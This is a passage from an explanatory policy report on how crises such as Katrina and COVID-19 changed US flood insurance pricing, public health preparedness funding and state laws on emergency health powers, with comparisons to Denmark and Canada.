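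Many people bought flood insurance after Katrina but did not keep it long. The number of policies grew by 14.3 percent in 2006, compared with at most 4 percent in the other years studied. Only 48 percent of the policies bought in 2006 were still in force three years later, compared with 57 percent of those bought in 2003. The housing crash probably contributed to the difference, since people who lost their homes also lost their policies.

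Flood insurance policies inside official high-risk zones did not last significantly longer than policies outside them, even though owners with federally backed mortgages must buy insurance if their home is in such a zone. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that lenders ask for proof of insurance when they make the loan but may not check that the owner renews it. Many mortgages are also transferred to distant banks that know little about local floods.

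People who made a small claim in their first year kept their insurance longer than people who made none, perhaps because they had seen it pay out. People who made very large claims dropped it sooner. Some had probably moved out of a ruined house, and others may have believed that a second flood was unlikely so soon after the first. This is the only hint in these studies that a flood left households less protected than before, and it is weak because nobody knows how many of them moved.

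Some households may have dropped their insurance for good reasons. Many were short of money, and Gallagher notes that most homeowners paid 30 to 40 percent more than the programme's estimate of their expected damage. Even so, people probably underestimate the risk. A 1 percent chance of flooding each year, the minimum for the official high-risk zone, sounds small, but over a 30-year mortgage it adds up to a 26 percent chance of at least one flood.

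Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose multi-year policies tied to the property instead of the owner. A household that bought one while worried would stay covered after the worry faded. Gallagher also thinks locking in the higher level of insurance would probably help homeowners, though some may buy more than they need just after a flood.

### Biggert-Waters and its reversal

Households that stop buying insurance mostly put themselves at risk, but the programme's prices affect everyone. When the programme began, it offered cheaper rates to older buildings, many of which stood where nobody would have built if they had seen a flood map. Premiums that are too low encourage people to stay in such places and leave taxpayers to cover the losses. With premiums this low, Katrina left the programme deep in debt. By June 2012, it owed the Treasury more than $18 billion, according to *Fixing a Broken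 National Flood Insurance Program* (Huber, 2012).

Congress responded with the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act, which President Obama signed on July 6, 2012, as part of a transport bill. The House had passed it by 373 to 52 and the Senate by 74 to 19. *Troubled Waters*, a history of the programme by Knowles and the economist Howard Kunreuther, credits the debt with convincing policymakers that small fixes were no longer enough. If so, Katrina did lead to reform, but it did so through the debt and took seven years, long after most of the public alarm had faded.

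The act moved premiums towards the actual risk over five years for owners of second homes, owners of properties that had flooded severely or repeatedly, and recent buyers. It also authorised $400 million a year for better flood maps and ordered a study of how to help people who could not afford the new premiums. Knowles describes one possible design, in which poorer households would get vouchers towards their premiums if they made their homes safer.

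Hurricane Sandy struck the East Coast less than four months later, killing 148 people and causing an estimated $68 billion in losses. Even so, in March 2014 Congress passed the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act, which restored many of the subsidies and slowed the premium increases for second homes and repeatedly flooded properties.

Knowles cites a 2013 GAO estimate that only about 8 percent of policyholders faced an immediate premium increase, which would be roughly 450,000 of the programme's 5.6 million policies. These included the most heavily subsidised, so some of the increases were very large. The benefit of reform was spread much more thinly. Even if reform had paid off the entire $18 billion debt, the benefit would have been about $150 per American household, and few would have noticed. This fits Downs's third stage, in which people discover what a solution costs them.

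The higher premiums also worried people who did not own a flood-prone house. If a seller pays $1,000 a year for flood insurance but a buyer would have to pay $4,000, the buyer faces an extra $3,000 a year. For buyers who discount future costs at 5 percent a year, that should lower their offers by about $60,000. Such a drop hurts sellers, estate agents and builders, and can also hurt local governments that depend on property taxes.

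Mary Landrieu, a senator from Louisiana, had opposed the act before it passed and led the campaign against it. At congressional hearings in the autumn of 2013, experts from the home-building and real-estate industries backed her and criticised FEMA for not properly assessing the law's effect on customers. Maxine Waters, the California congresswoman whose name is on the act, said she would never have drafted it if she had known its effects.

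Sandy helped the opponents in several ways. FEMA was slow to settle claims from the storm, so they could point out that it was raising premiums while flooded families waited for their money. FEMA also issued interim flood maps to guide rebuilding, because the existing maps for parts of New York and New Jersey were more than 25 years old. In places that adopted the interim maps, owners with storm damage would have to build higher and safer. This would lower their future premiums, but they had to find the money just after losing their homes. Since relief tends to win votes, few politicians had much reason to defend raising premiums for people who had just been flooded.

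It is less clear that Sandy caused the reversal. Landrieu opposed the reform before the storm, and the campaign against it peaked about a year after the storm, in late 2013, when many of the new rates took effect. Much of the resistance came from Louisiana, outside the area Sandy damaged. The new rates would probably have provoked a fight without any hurricane. Sandy most likely made it easier for opponents to win, and it did not protect the reform in the way focusing-event theory would predict.

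The opponents also had a reasonable case. Congress had raised prices before anyone had designed help for poorer households, and in some places it relied on outdated maps to decide who was at risk. Higher prices can also leave people uninsured. Collier et al. found that demand fell sharply when a reform reduced subsidies for one vulnerable group of policyholders, although the Georgia study found that price had relatively little effect on how many people bought insurance. But Congress could have given vouchers to those who needed them instead of restoring subsidies, many of which went to properties regardless of the owner's income.

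### Risk Rating 2.0 and the programme in 2026

FEMA itself made the next attempt to charge for risk. In October 2021 it introduced a pricing system called Risk Rating 2.0 for new policies, then extended it to renewals from April 2022. The old prices depended heavily on a building's zone on the flood map. The new ones account for each building's features, such as its distance from water and the cost of rebuilding it, and for more kinds of flooding, including heavy rain. Some premiums fell as a result.

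Existing customers move to their new price gradually because the law limits yearly increases, to 18 percent for most main homes. Someone who pays $600 a year and should pay $1,800 would need seven annual increases to reach the full price. New customers generally pay it at once. The programme therefore continues to undercharge many people for years, but it avoids the sudden jumps that turned homeowners against Biggert-Waters. FEMA also did not need a new vote in Congress, which may have made the system harder to stop.

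GAO's *Flood Insurance* (October 2026) reports that the number of federal flood insurance policies fell from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2026. GAO says growth in private insurance offset the decline, but private insurers held only 14 percent of all policies in 2025, or roughly 700,000, so they may not have made up for all of it. ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don’t have it* (2026) links the decline to the programme's rising prices. The decline began well before Risk Rating 2.0, so its prices cannot explain all of it.

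As of April 2026, 86 percent of high-risk properties had no federal flood insurance. GAO estimates that 43 percent of properties in the official high-risk zones have flood insurance, compared with 2 percent elsewhere, and calls the mortgage requirement the main reason people buy it. The requirement does not cover about 13 million high-risk properties outside the zones, partly because FEMA's maps do not fully capture flooding from heavy rain. Some owners also expect more government disaster aid than they would get, so the prospect of relief may discourage people from preparing. In parts of eastern Kentucky, where a flood devastated several towns in July 2022, no more than 5 percent of properties have flood insurance (Phillis and Wildeman, 2026, *Takeaways from the AP's analysis on the fundamental flaws*).

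The National Flood Insurance Program's last long-term authorisation ended in 2017, and Congress has not agreed on another. Simpson (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week*, counts more than 35 short-term extensions since then. The programme lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, and for two days in February 2026. During a lapse it cannot sell new policies, which can delay house sales. The current extension runs until December 11, 2026. One bill before Congress, H.R. 5484, would extend the programme for five years and fund more flood protection, but it would also put a new cap on yearly premium increases.

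## How pandemic funding rose and fell after COVID

COVID-19 set off a huge surge in public health funding, but by 2026 much of that money had run out or governments had taken it back. A health department can lose many of its staff at once when the grant paying them ends. Such losses are the second half of public health's cycle of panic and neglect.

### How emergency money works

Congress passes regular public health budgets each year, usually starting from the previous year's figures. In an emergency it adds one-off sums, called supplemental appropriations, which agencies generally have to commit by a fixed date. Much of the money goes to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Trust for America's Health (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns for more public health spending, says CDC passes on more than 80 percent of its funds to states, local health departments and other partners.

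The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) lists one-off sums of about $2 billion for the H1N1 flu in 2009, $1.8 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $394 million for Zika in 2016. For COVID, CDC has awarded $59.6 billion in grants to state, tribal and local agencies, as much as its main preparedness grant would provide in 81 years at the current rate.

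Suppose a county health department has a regular budget of $2 million a year, which pays for 20 people. It then receives a federal emergency grant of $3 million over three years, enough to hire ten more. Recruiting takes most of the first year. Because the grant has an end date, the county can offer only temporary contracts, and in the third year the new staff start leaving for permanent jobs. When the grant ends, the department is back to 20 people. If the county had saved money by moving two permanent posts onto the grant, it would end up with 18, fewer than before the outbreak.

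Some of the real drops are much steeper. CDC's programme for tracking pathogens through their genes has a regular budget of about $40 million a year. In 2021 it received a one-off $1.7 billion, which ended in 2024. A national system that tests sewage for viruses was built with more than $500 million in emergency money, and its proposed budget for 2025 was $20 million.

Part of this decline is reasonable. A laboratory that bought sequencing machines in 2021 doesn't have to buy them again, and laboratories don't need to sequence as many COVID samples now. But the machines are of little use without people to run them. Another drop is coming. By January 2024, CDC had awarded $4.35 billion to 107 health departments for basic capacity such as data systems and laboratories, and more than $3.8 billion of it expires in the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

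### The regular preparedness grants

Losing emergency money matters less if the regular budget grows enough to replace it. The main regular grant is Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP), which began in 2002, after the 2001 anthrax attacks. It supports 62 state, local and territorial health departments, and CDC (2026) calls it their only federal source of public health preparedness funding. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), departments have used it for laboratories, disease tracking and salaries. In return, they must complete 34 activities over five years, such as rehearsing their response to a flu pandemic.

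The table shows what Congress has given PHEP in selected years. The figures come from Trust for America's Health (2023) and the same group's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). The 2027 proposals come from *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026) by NACCHO, the association of local health departments. The right-hand column gives approximate amounts adjusted for consumer prices.

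| Fiscal year | PHEP funding ($ million) | In 2026 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 918 | 1,650 |
| 2020 | 675 | 860 |
| 2021 | 695 | 860 |
| 2022 | 715 | 820 |
| 2023 | 735 | 800 |
| 2025 | 735 | 760 |
| 2026 | 735 | 735 |
| 2027, President's request | 350 | 340 |
| 2027, House committee bill | 750 | 730 |

Congress set the 2020 budget just before the pandemic. Since then, funding for the Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) program has grown by 9 percent before inflation but fallen by about 15 percent after it. PHEP funding did not surge during the pandemic because the emergency money went through other channels. Most of the program's decline came before COVID, as its funding fell by nearly half after inflation between 2003 and 2020.

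CDC's total budget, in 2024 dollars, rose from $8.7 billion in 2019 to $9.4 billion in 2023, according to Trust for America's Health. Congress has kept it almost flat in nominal terms since then, so inflation had brought it back to about $8.7 billion by 2026.

These figures measure funding, and nobody knows how closely readiness follows it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, has defined 15 capabilities that a prepared health department should have, such as large-scale testing for a new disease. GAO found that HHS does not collect or analyse information on whether health departments have these capabilities.

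### What Congress funded and what it took back

In September 2021 the Biden administration published a plan to spend about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, more than a third of it on vaccines. It asked for the first $15 billion in a large spending bill then before Congress. Democrats argued over the bill's total cost for most of a year, and the version that passed in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, contained no money for the plan. In 2023 the administration asked for $20 billion over five years, including $6.1 billion for CDC (Congressional Research Service, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, 2023), but Congress did not provide that money either.

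The plan's cost seems to have been the main obstacle the first time it was refused, as in the third stage of Downs's cycle. Forgetting cannot explain that refusal, because COVID was killing more than a thousand Americans a day in the autumn of 2021.

Congress raised CDC's regular budget by 9.0 percent in 2022 and 11.2 percent in 2023. Together these increases added about $1.6 billion a year across all of CDC's work. The 2021 plan would have cost between $6.5 billion and $9 billion a year for pandemics alone.

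Congress began taking money back in June 2023, when it passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a deal between President Biden and House Republicans to suspend the limit on federal borrowing. The act cancelled COVID money that agencies had not yet spent, including $945 million from vaccine programmes, $430 million from disease tracking and more than $300 million from CDC's work abroad, according to Trust for America's Health. Officials had planned to use much of this money to strengthen ordinary public health services.

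Three months later, parts of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act expired. The Act, first passed in 2006 and renewed twice, provides the legal framework for federal work on health emergencies. Its programmes stayed open because Congress can keep funding programmes after their authorisation expires, and it did so. But without a renewal, the law misses its regular review, and some of the powers it grants depend on short extensions. In May 2026 Trust for America's Health (2026) was still asking Congress to renew it.

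### The cancelled state grants

In late March 2025, HHS announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in COVID-era grants run by CDC, and another $1 billion for mental health and addiction services. About $8.9 billion of the total came from a programme that pays for disease tracking and laboratories. HHS argued that the pandemic was over and that Americans had moved on years ago.

The pandemic emergency had ended, but states were also using the money for other diseases. The country had 48 measles outbreaks in 2025, and state laboratories had to confirm the cases. Some states sued, and courts blocked the cancellations for them, but the case was unresolved at the end of the year. By May 13, 2026, HHS had terminated 444 CDC grants of all kinds, with $5.8 billion unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

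The announced cuts did some damage even where courts blocked them. Puthiery Va, who runs Maine's public health agency, told Trust for America's Health that uncertain funding makes it hard to plan and stay prepared. At least 12 states reduced their own public health funding in fiscal year 2025, although most kept theirs level or raised it.

The President's 2026 budget proposed cutting the Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) programme by 52 percent, but Congress kept its funding at $735 million. Congress also wrote the amount for each CDC programme into law for the first time, and required HHS to give the appropriations committees three days' notice before ending a grant.

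Preparedness work can suffer even after Congress has funded it. In June 2025 CDC told states that it planned to cut the base portion of their Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants by 25 percent, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *PHEP Grant Award Update*. Between the end of fiscal year 2024 and May 2026, CDC lost about 3,600 staff, or 28 percent of its workforce. According to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026), this loss and delayed and interrupted grants weakened programmes whose budgets had survived.

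The 2027 budget is unsettled. The President has again asked to cut PHEP by half, while the House committee's bill would raise it slightly. The same bill would abolish the equivalent grants for hospitals, which total $240 million for 2026 according to ASPR (2026), the HHS agency that runs them. Overall, the bill would cut combined funding for the two grants by 23 percent, from $975 million to $750 million. The government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to March 19, 2027.

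### Funding for other countries

The same contrast between emergency and regular money appears abroad. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that donors spent $91.6 billion on COVID health support for poorer countries between 2020 and 2023, mostly to respond to the pandemic. It puts the cost of preparing for future pandemics at around $10 billion a year, so the COVID money would have covered about nine years.

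Official estimates of the need are higher. A panel appointed by the G20 group of large economies called for at least $34 billion a year in extra public spending. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank put the yearly need at $31.1 billion, including about $10.5 billion in new aid. The G20's leaders endorsed these estimates in 2022.

That year the World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. Donors initially gave it about $2 billion. *Closing the Deal?* (Von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts its grants so far at $885 million, which is about how much new aid was needed every month under the official estimate.

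In May 2026, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* reported that overall development assistance was also falling, to levels not seen since 2009. The end of COVID aid cannot fully explain this drop, because aid was falling below its levels in the decade before the pandemic.

The board, which WHO and the World Bank created in 2018, concluded that the world is not safer from pandemics than it was ten years ago. It acknowledged that new programmes had improved some aspects of preparedness, but judged that growing risks, such as political division between countries, were offsetting the gains. Its most concrete evidence is that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poorer countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID vaccines. Mpox is less deadly and spreads less easily, so some of that delay may reflect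 lower urgency. The board's mandate ends in 2026, and it wants a permanent independent monitor to take over.

### What improved

The surge left some lasting gains. CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which predicts how outbreaks will spread, started with one-time funding in 2021 and received a regular budget of $50 million in 2023, which Congress cut to $41 million the next year. CDC also gained a regular budget line for the basic capacity of health departments, worth $360 million in 2026. This funding replaces only part of the $4.35 billion in emergency grants for the same purpose.

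Some improvements cost very little. By February 2026, 41 states had joined an agreement that lets nurses work across state lines without a new licence, which makes it easier to send them where an outbreak is worst. Forty-nine states have a written plan for six to eight weeks of heavy demand on their laboratories.

Countries also agreed on new rules. Amended International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025 and created a higher level of global alert, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet open for signature because governments are still negotiating how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them.

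### Are the official estimates too high?

Von Agris and colleagues argue that the official estimates exaggerate the danger, so some of the missing money was never worth spending. They are part of REPPARE, a University of Leeds research group that re-examines the case for pandemic preparedness. The Brownstone Institute, an American think tank founded by opponents of COVID lockdowns, paid for their research. This funding is a reason to check their argument, but WHO and the World Bank also have an interest, because both run programmes that would receive the money.

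They make three main objections:

- Recorded outbreaks have become more frequent partly because laboratories can now detect them. Genetic tests that identify a new virus did not exist in the 1960s, so many small outbreaks must have gone unnoticed.
- Forecasts of future deaths rely on epidemics from before antibiotics. One influential estimate, by the economist Rachel Glennerster and colleagues, uses the record from 1600 to 1945.
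- The same estimate puts the cost of pandemics at over $700 billion a year by assuming that governments would again close schools and businesses. It also gives every death the same value, although COVID mostly killed old people.

The group calculates that epidemics and pandemics killed about 19,000 people a year in the half-century before COVID, scaled to today's population. Malaria kills more than 600,000 people a year and tuberculosis 1.2 million.

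The first objection is sound, but even a steady risk may be enough to justify preparing. The average of 19,000 deaths a year is a much weaker argument because it depends on when the count starts and stops. It amounts to fewer than a million deaths over fifty years. The flu pandemic of 1968–69 alone killed more than that, so the count must leave it out. The count also stops just before COVID.

Counting over a longer period gives a very different result. The total from 1957 to 2025 includes the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which each killed just over a million people, and COVID, which killed between 7.5 and 12.5 million by the figures von Agris and colleagues cite. Scaled for population, that total averages roughly 200,000 to 270,000 deaths a year. If the count goes back to the 1918 flu, which killed about 50 million people when the world's population was much smaller, the average rises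 above 2 million a year.

Whether the spending is worthwhile depends heavily on how many people pandemics kill. If each life is valued at $1.3 million, as Glennerster and colleagues do, spending $31.1 billion a year would have to prevent about 24,000 deaths a year to pay for itself through lives saved alone. If pandemics kill 19,000 people a year, it could not do so even by preventing every death. If they kill 200,000 to 270,000, it would have to prevent around one death in ten, which is plausible though unproven. Counting avoided economic losses would reduce the number of deaths it needs to prevent.

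The main question is whether something like the 1918 flu could happen again. Von Agris and colleagues point out that bacterial infections, which antibiotics can now treat, caused a large share of the 1918 deaths, which is a good reason to expect a repeat to be less deadly. But antibiotics don't work on viruses, and COVID killed millions despite modern medicine. The group treats COVID as an outlier and notes that it may have escaped from a laboratory, but preparedness would also be useful against a laboratory leak.

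The critics' strongest argument is about the return on spending. The G20 panel promised a return of 300 to one. Three hundred times $34 billion is about $10 trillion, which is close to the cost of the whole COVID pandemic. The panel therefore seems to have divided the full cost of a pandemic by a single year of spending, but governments would have to spend every year until the next pandemic. Von Agris and colleagues cite a study estimating that a pandemic as severe as COVID occurs about once in 129 years. If 129 years of spending prevented one such pandemic entirely, the return would be about 2.3 to one. The spending could still be a good investment, since smaller and larger pandemics would add to the benefit.

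The world spends about $3.9 billion a year on malaria, which kills more people than pandemics do by all of these averages except the one that includes the 1918 flu. A health minister in a country with widespread malaria could reasonably fund bed nets before virus surveillance.

### Fatigue, debt or smaller government

Fatigue best explains Congress's failure to act in 2023. After the emergency ended, Congress turned down the $20 billion request and let the preparedness act lapse. It also made no plan to replace most of the expiring grants. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues showed that voters' interest had fallen only a little, so interest seems to have fallen more in Congress than among the public.

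The 2023 clawback was mainly about debt. Negotiators wanted savings, and leftover COVID money was easy to give up because the emergency was over, so fatigue probably influenced what they chose to cut. The pandemic also contributed indirectly, since COVID relief had added trillions of dollars to the debt. The link between the pandemic's fiscal toll and later cuts is clearer in Britain, where the government announced in November 2020 that it would cut foreign aid from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of national income and blamed the pandemic's damage to the public finances.

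In February 2025 the British government said it would cut aid again, to 0.3 percent of national income, this time to pay for defence. The United States cut its foreign aid across the board that year. These decisions would probably have hurt pandemic preparedness even if COVID had never happened. However, the American administration cited WHO's handling of COVID as a reason for withdrawing from the agency.

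The American cuts of 2025 also look mostly like part of a wider effort to shrink government. ASPPH, an association of public health schools, found that the administration's 2026 budget cut CDC as a whole by slightly more than half, about the same proportion as it cut PHEP. A reaction to COVID in particular would probably have cut pandemic preparedness more than the rest of public health. Within two weeks of the HHS announcement, FEMA also cancelled its BRIC grants, which funded protection against floods and fires and had nothing to do with COVID.

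The 2027 request is harder to explain this way, because it would halve PHEP again but raise CDC's budget for genetic disease tracking from $43 million to $66 million. This suggests that the administration wants to move preparedness away from the states more than it wants to abandon it. The House committee's bill also doesn't fit simple neglect of outbreaks, since it would slightly increase PHEP while cutting domestic HIV prevention by 78 percent.

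COVID probably did not cause the long decline of the core grants, because PHEP had been losing value since 2003. Congress had also been diverting money since 2013 from the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which supplies about 15 percent of CDC's regular budget. Trust for America's Health puts the total loss through 2029 at $12.95 billion. The pandemic slowed the overall decline for about two years, although PHEP kept losing value during that time.

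## Political backlash against public health authorities after COVID

Fatigue helps explain why Congress let pandemic money run out, but not why state legislatures took powers away from health officials. Many people who wanted those powers cut remembered COVID well and objected to how the authorities had handled it. Backlash is organised opposition to protective measures or to the people who imposed them. It takes more effort than letting a grant lapse through inattention, because repealing a power requires someone to draft a bill and find the votes.

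Backlash can also begin before the danger has passed. About 400,000 Americans had died of COVID by January 2021, when state legislatures began considering hundreds of bills on emergency health powers. The toll later reached 1.16 million, so roughly two-thirds of the deaths came after that point.

Some crises have led legislatures to expand health officials' powers rather than restrict them. After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, many states gave health agencies more emergency authority, often by adopting parts of a model law published that December, according to Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations. Hardly anyone had lived under such powers at the time, but nearly everyone had by 2021.

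### How the response became a party question

The losses caused by the COVID response were easy to see. A restaurant owner who had to close knew how much money the order cost and which official had signed it. The benefits were as hard to see as a levee's, but unlike a levee, the response put some people out of business.

Party leaders then took sides. The pandemic reached the United States, a deeply polarised country, at the start of a presidential election year, and Sullivan's *Lessons of the Plague Years* describes how quickly it became politicised. In April 2020 President Trump used Twitter to call for the "liberation" of three states whose Democratic governors had ordered people to stay at home.

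Public opinion soon divided along the same lines. The table shows poll results from the Pew Research Center, Gallup and KFF, which studies health policy. Pew and Gallup count independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Percentage who | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust CDC for information on the coronavirus (KFF) | April 2020 | 90 | 86 |
| | September 2020 | 60 | 74 |
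| Trust CDC for information on vaccines (KFF) | January 2026 | 43 | 55 |
| Have confidence in scientists (Pew) | April 2020 | 85 | 91 |
| | October 2024 | 66 | 88 |
| Call childhood vaccination extremely important (Gallup) | 2019 | 52 | 67 |
| | 2024 | 26 | 63 |
| Had received a COVID vaccine (KFF) | October 2021 | 61 | 90 |

At the start of the pandemic, Republicans trusted the CDC at least as much as Democrats did. Republicans' trust fell by 30 points in five months under a Republican president, so distrust of a government run by the other party cannot fully explain the drop. Democrats' trust was also low by January 2026, after the second Trump administration had cut the agency's staff and changed its vaccine advice.

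The Gallup results concern childhood vaccines in general, which suggests that anger about COVID measures spread to much older vaccines. However, the partisan gap was already 15 points in 2019, and COVID widened it.

The partisan division probably caused deaths. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched death records in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations. Once all adults could get vaccinated, the excess death rate was 43 percent higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats. There had been no such gap before vaccines were widely available.

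### What the state legislatures changed

Researchers at Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research counted the resulting legislation in *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023) and found 1,531 bills on emergency health authority, of which 191 became law, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers extended the count to October 2023 in *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (2024).

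| Laws that | January 2021 to May 2022 | May 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit officials' emergency authority | 65 | 12 |
| Strengthen that authority | 17 | 4 |
| Regulate particular measures, such as mask or vaccine rules | 163 | 35 |
| Stop local governments from using particular measures | 30 | 6 |
| All laws counted | 191 | 42 |

Some of the 163 laws on particular measures may not have been restrictions. The later count separates restrictions from expansions, and 15 of its 35 laws expanded protective measures, for example by letting more kinds of health workers give vaccines. The slowdown is also smaller than it looks, because the earlier period covers most of two annual legislative sessions and the later one covers little more than one.

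State restrictions on public health powers vary widely. According to NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026), at least 15 laws in 11 states make it harder to declare a health emergency, which lets officials bring in extra staff and suspend rules that slow them down. Kansas and Utah limited quarantine and isolation, while Florida, Oklahoma and Texas limited mask mandates. In Tennessee, officials can no longer close churches during an emergency, according to a newspaper report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

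Bills against routine vaccination requirements have had less success. Huang Briggs and colleagues found 196 bills in early 2023 on school vaccination rules or who may give vaccines. Only 11 passed, and eight of those made vaccines easier to get. Two of the other three were companion bills in Tennessee that ended vaccination requirements for home-schooled children.

Campaigners have since become more ambitious. In 2025 Idaho barred businesses and schools from requiring vaccines, and The Epoch Times (2026) reports that a coalition of 15 groups wants every state to pass a similar law. A Florida bill to remove the school vaccine requirements from state law failed in committee in 2026, according to the *Legislative Round up* (2026) of the Association of Immunization Managers (AIM). AIM counted 463 vaccine bills of all kinds by June 2026, down 31 percent from the year before (*2025-2026 State Legislative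 Sessions Report*, 2026). The backlash may therefore have peaked in the legislatures, but most of the laws it produced remain.

There is little evidence yet of how these laws affect people's health. They mostly restrict emergency powers, and the country has not had another emergency on the scale of COVID. Elizabeth Platt, one of the Temple researchers, told NPR that officials in some states would lose time working out which powers they still had. Some officials have also become reluctant to use their remaining powers after being harassed and threatened over COVID.

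The share of kindergartners with an exemption from a required vaccine rose from 2.5 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 3.6 percent in 2024–25, according to the CDC. Exemptions rose in most states, including many that had not changed their laws, so changing attitudes probably explain more of the increase than legislation.

### The case that officials overreached

Legislatures may have been right to limit some of these powers. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes the fullest argument that the COVID response went wrong. They point out that officials who wrote pandemic plans before 2020 were sceptical of measures such as long closures, because the evidence for them was weak and they would do great harm. In 2019, for example, WHO advised against quarantining people exposed to pandemic flu. Governments set such doubts aside within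 weeks in March 2020. Macedo and Lee argue that governments then failed to weigh the harm to children's education and to people who could not work from home, and that senior scientists treated reasonable critics as dangerous.

Their main evidence on results is a comparison of American states. Democratic states generally kept restrictions and school closures in place longer, but Macedo and Lee find that these states had no clear advantage in COVID deaths until vaccines arrived. The comparison cannot settle whether longer restrictions saved lives, because the virus struck crowded places such as New York before anyone knew how to respond, and many people stayed at home without an order. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the longest closures saved many lives.

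Oversight was also weak in places. *Public health ethics* describes a legal challenge to a night-time curfew in Melbourne. The court dismissed the challenge because the official who signed the order had considered the curfew justified. It did not decide whether the evidence supported the curfew. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* reports that the Czech government declared a state of emergency unconstitutionally, and that critics in many countries wanted to return control to legislatures.

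These complaints support some of the American laws much better than others. Michelle Mello of Stanford and colleagues examined 65 laws from 24 states whose restrictions apply beyond COVID, and Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024) summarises their findings. Some of the laws add procedural checks, such as requiring officials to explain their orders or shortening the time a governor's emergency can last without a vote. These checks address the problem Macedo and Lee describe by forcing officials to justify a measure as its harms grow. James Hodge, a public health law scholar at Arizona State University, told NPR that he is "fine with" this added accountability.

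Other laws ban or limit the measures themselves. Mello and colleagues found that four states had newly banned requirements for vaccines or proof of vaccination, five had banned mask mandates, seven had limited officials' ability to close businesses, and 11 had restricted limits on religious gatherings. Such a ban applies equally to a disease that kills one patient in a thousand and to one that kills one in ten. Doubts about whether long closures were worthwhile against COVID are not a good reason to rule out short ones against a much deadlier disease.

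Religious gatherings are a partial exception. In November 2020 the Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on worship because they were stricter than the rules for comparable businesses. A law requiring equal treatment fixes that problem, but a law that bars officials from ever closing churches goes much further.

Party seems to explain which states limited public health powers after COVID better than the length of their restrictions does. If overreach were the main reason for these laws, the states with the longest restrictions should have passed the toughest ones, but mostly they did not. Axios' *COVID's legacy* (2025) describes the legislatures that cut health powers as mostly conservative, and many conservative states had lifted their restrictions early. Concern about unchecked power did cross party lines, as New York and New Jersey also limited their governors' emergency powers in 2021,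 according to Route Fifty's *The States With New Restrictions on Public Health Emergency Powers* (2021). Republican legislators may still have sincerely objected to even brief closures.

The pandemic response clearly helped cause these laws, because many of them restrict measures that officials had just used. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021), citing a Kaiser Health News investigation, attributes the laws to Republican legislators responding to voters angry about lockdowns and mask mandates. But in Indiana, which Republicans also control, the governor set up a commission on the weaknesses that COVID had exposed, and in 2023 the legislature adopted key recommendations, including more money for local health departments.

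### Denmark and Canada

Denmark also used strict measures, but Danes did not divide over them along party lines. In March 2020 parliament unanimously gave the government sweeping powers that would expire within a year. The government's first draft of a permanent replacement provoked weeks of protest that autumn, partly because it allowed compulsory vaccination. The parties negotiated, dropped that provision, and in February 2021 passed a law that lets a parliamentary committee block major restrictions.

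The Danes therefore responded to worries about overreach by keeping most of the government's powers but adding a check on their use. In February 2022 the government stopped classifying COVID as a critical threat to society, and nearly all restrictions ended. By then about 81 percent of Danes had received two vaccine doses, compared with about 64 percent of Americans.

Denmark also had political conflict during the pandemic. In November 2020 the government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink because it feared a mutated virus, then admitted that it had no legal authority to give the order. This led to an early election in 2022, but the dispute was about whether ministers had broken the law, and the parties did not divide over vaccines. Denmark is also a small country with high trust in government, and its parties usually have to work together to pass laws. American legislatures could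 copy the committee more easily than they could reproduce those conditions.

Canada has more in common with the United States, and its experience suggests that party leaders make a difference. Merkley and colleagues (2020) found no members of the Canadian parliament downplaying the pandemic in its early months, and Canadians' willingness to keep their distance had little to do with which party they supported. That agreement had weakened by early 2022, when truckers and their supporters occupied central Ottawa to protest vaccine rules and some Conservative politicians backed them.

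### The cancelled mRNA projects

In the United States, the backlash also reached federal research on vaccines for future pandemics. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making one piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognise it. Scientists can design one within days of getting a virus's genetic sequence. Most flu vaccine, by contrast, grows in chicken eggs and takes about six months to produce. In 2020, the first Trump administration spent billions of dollars on COVID vaccines, including mRNA ones.

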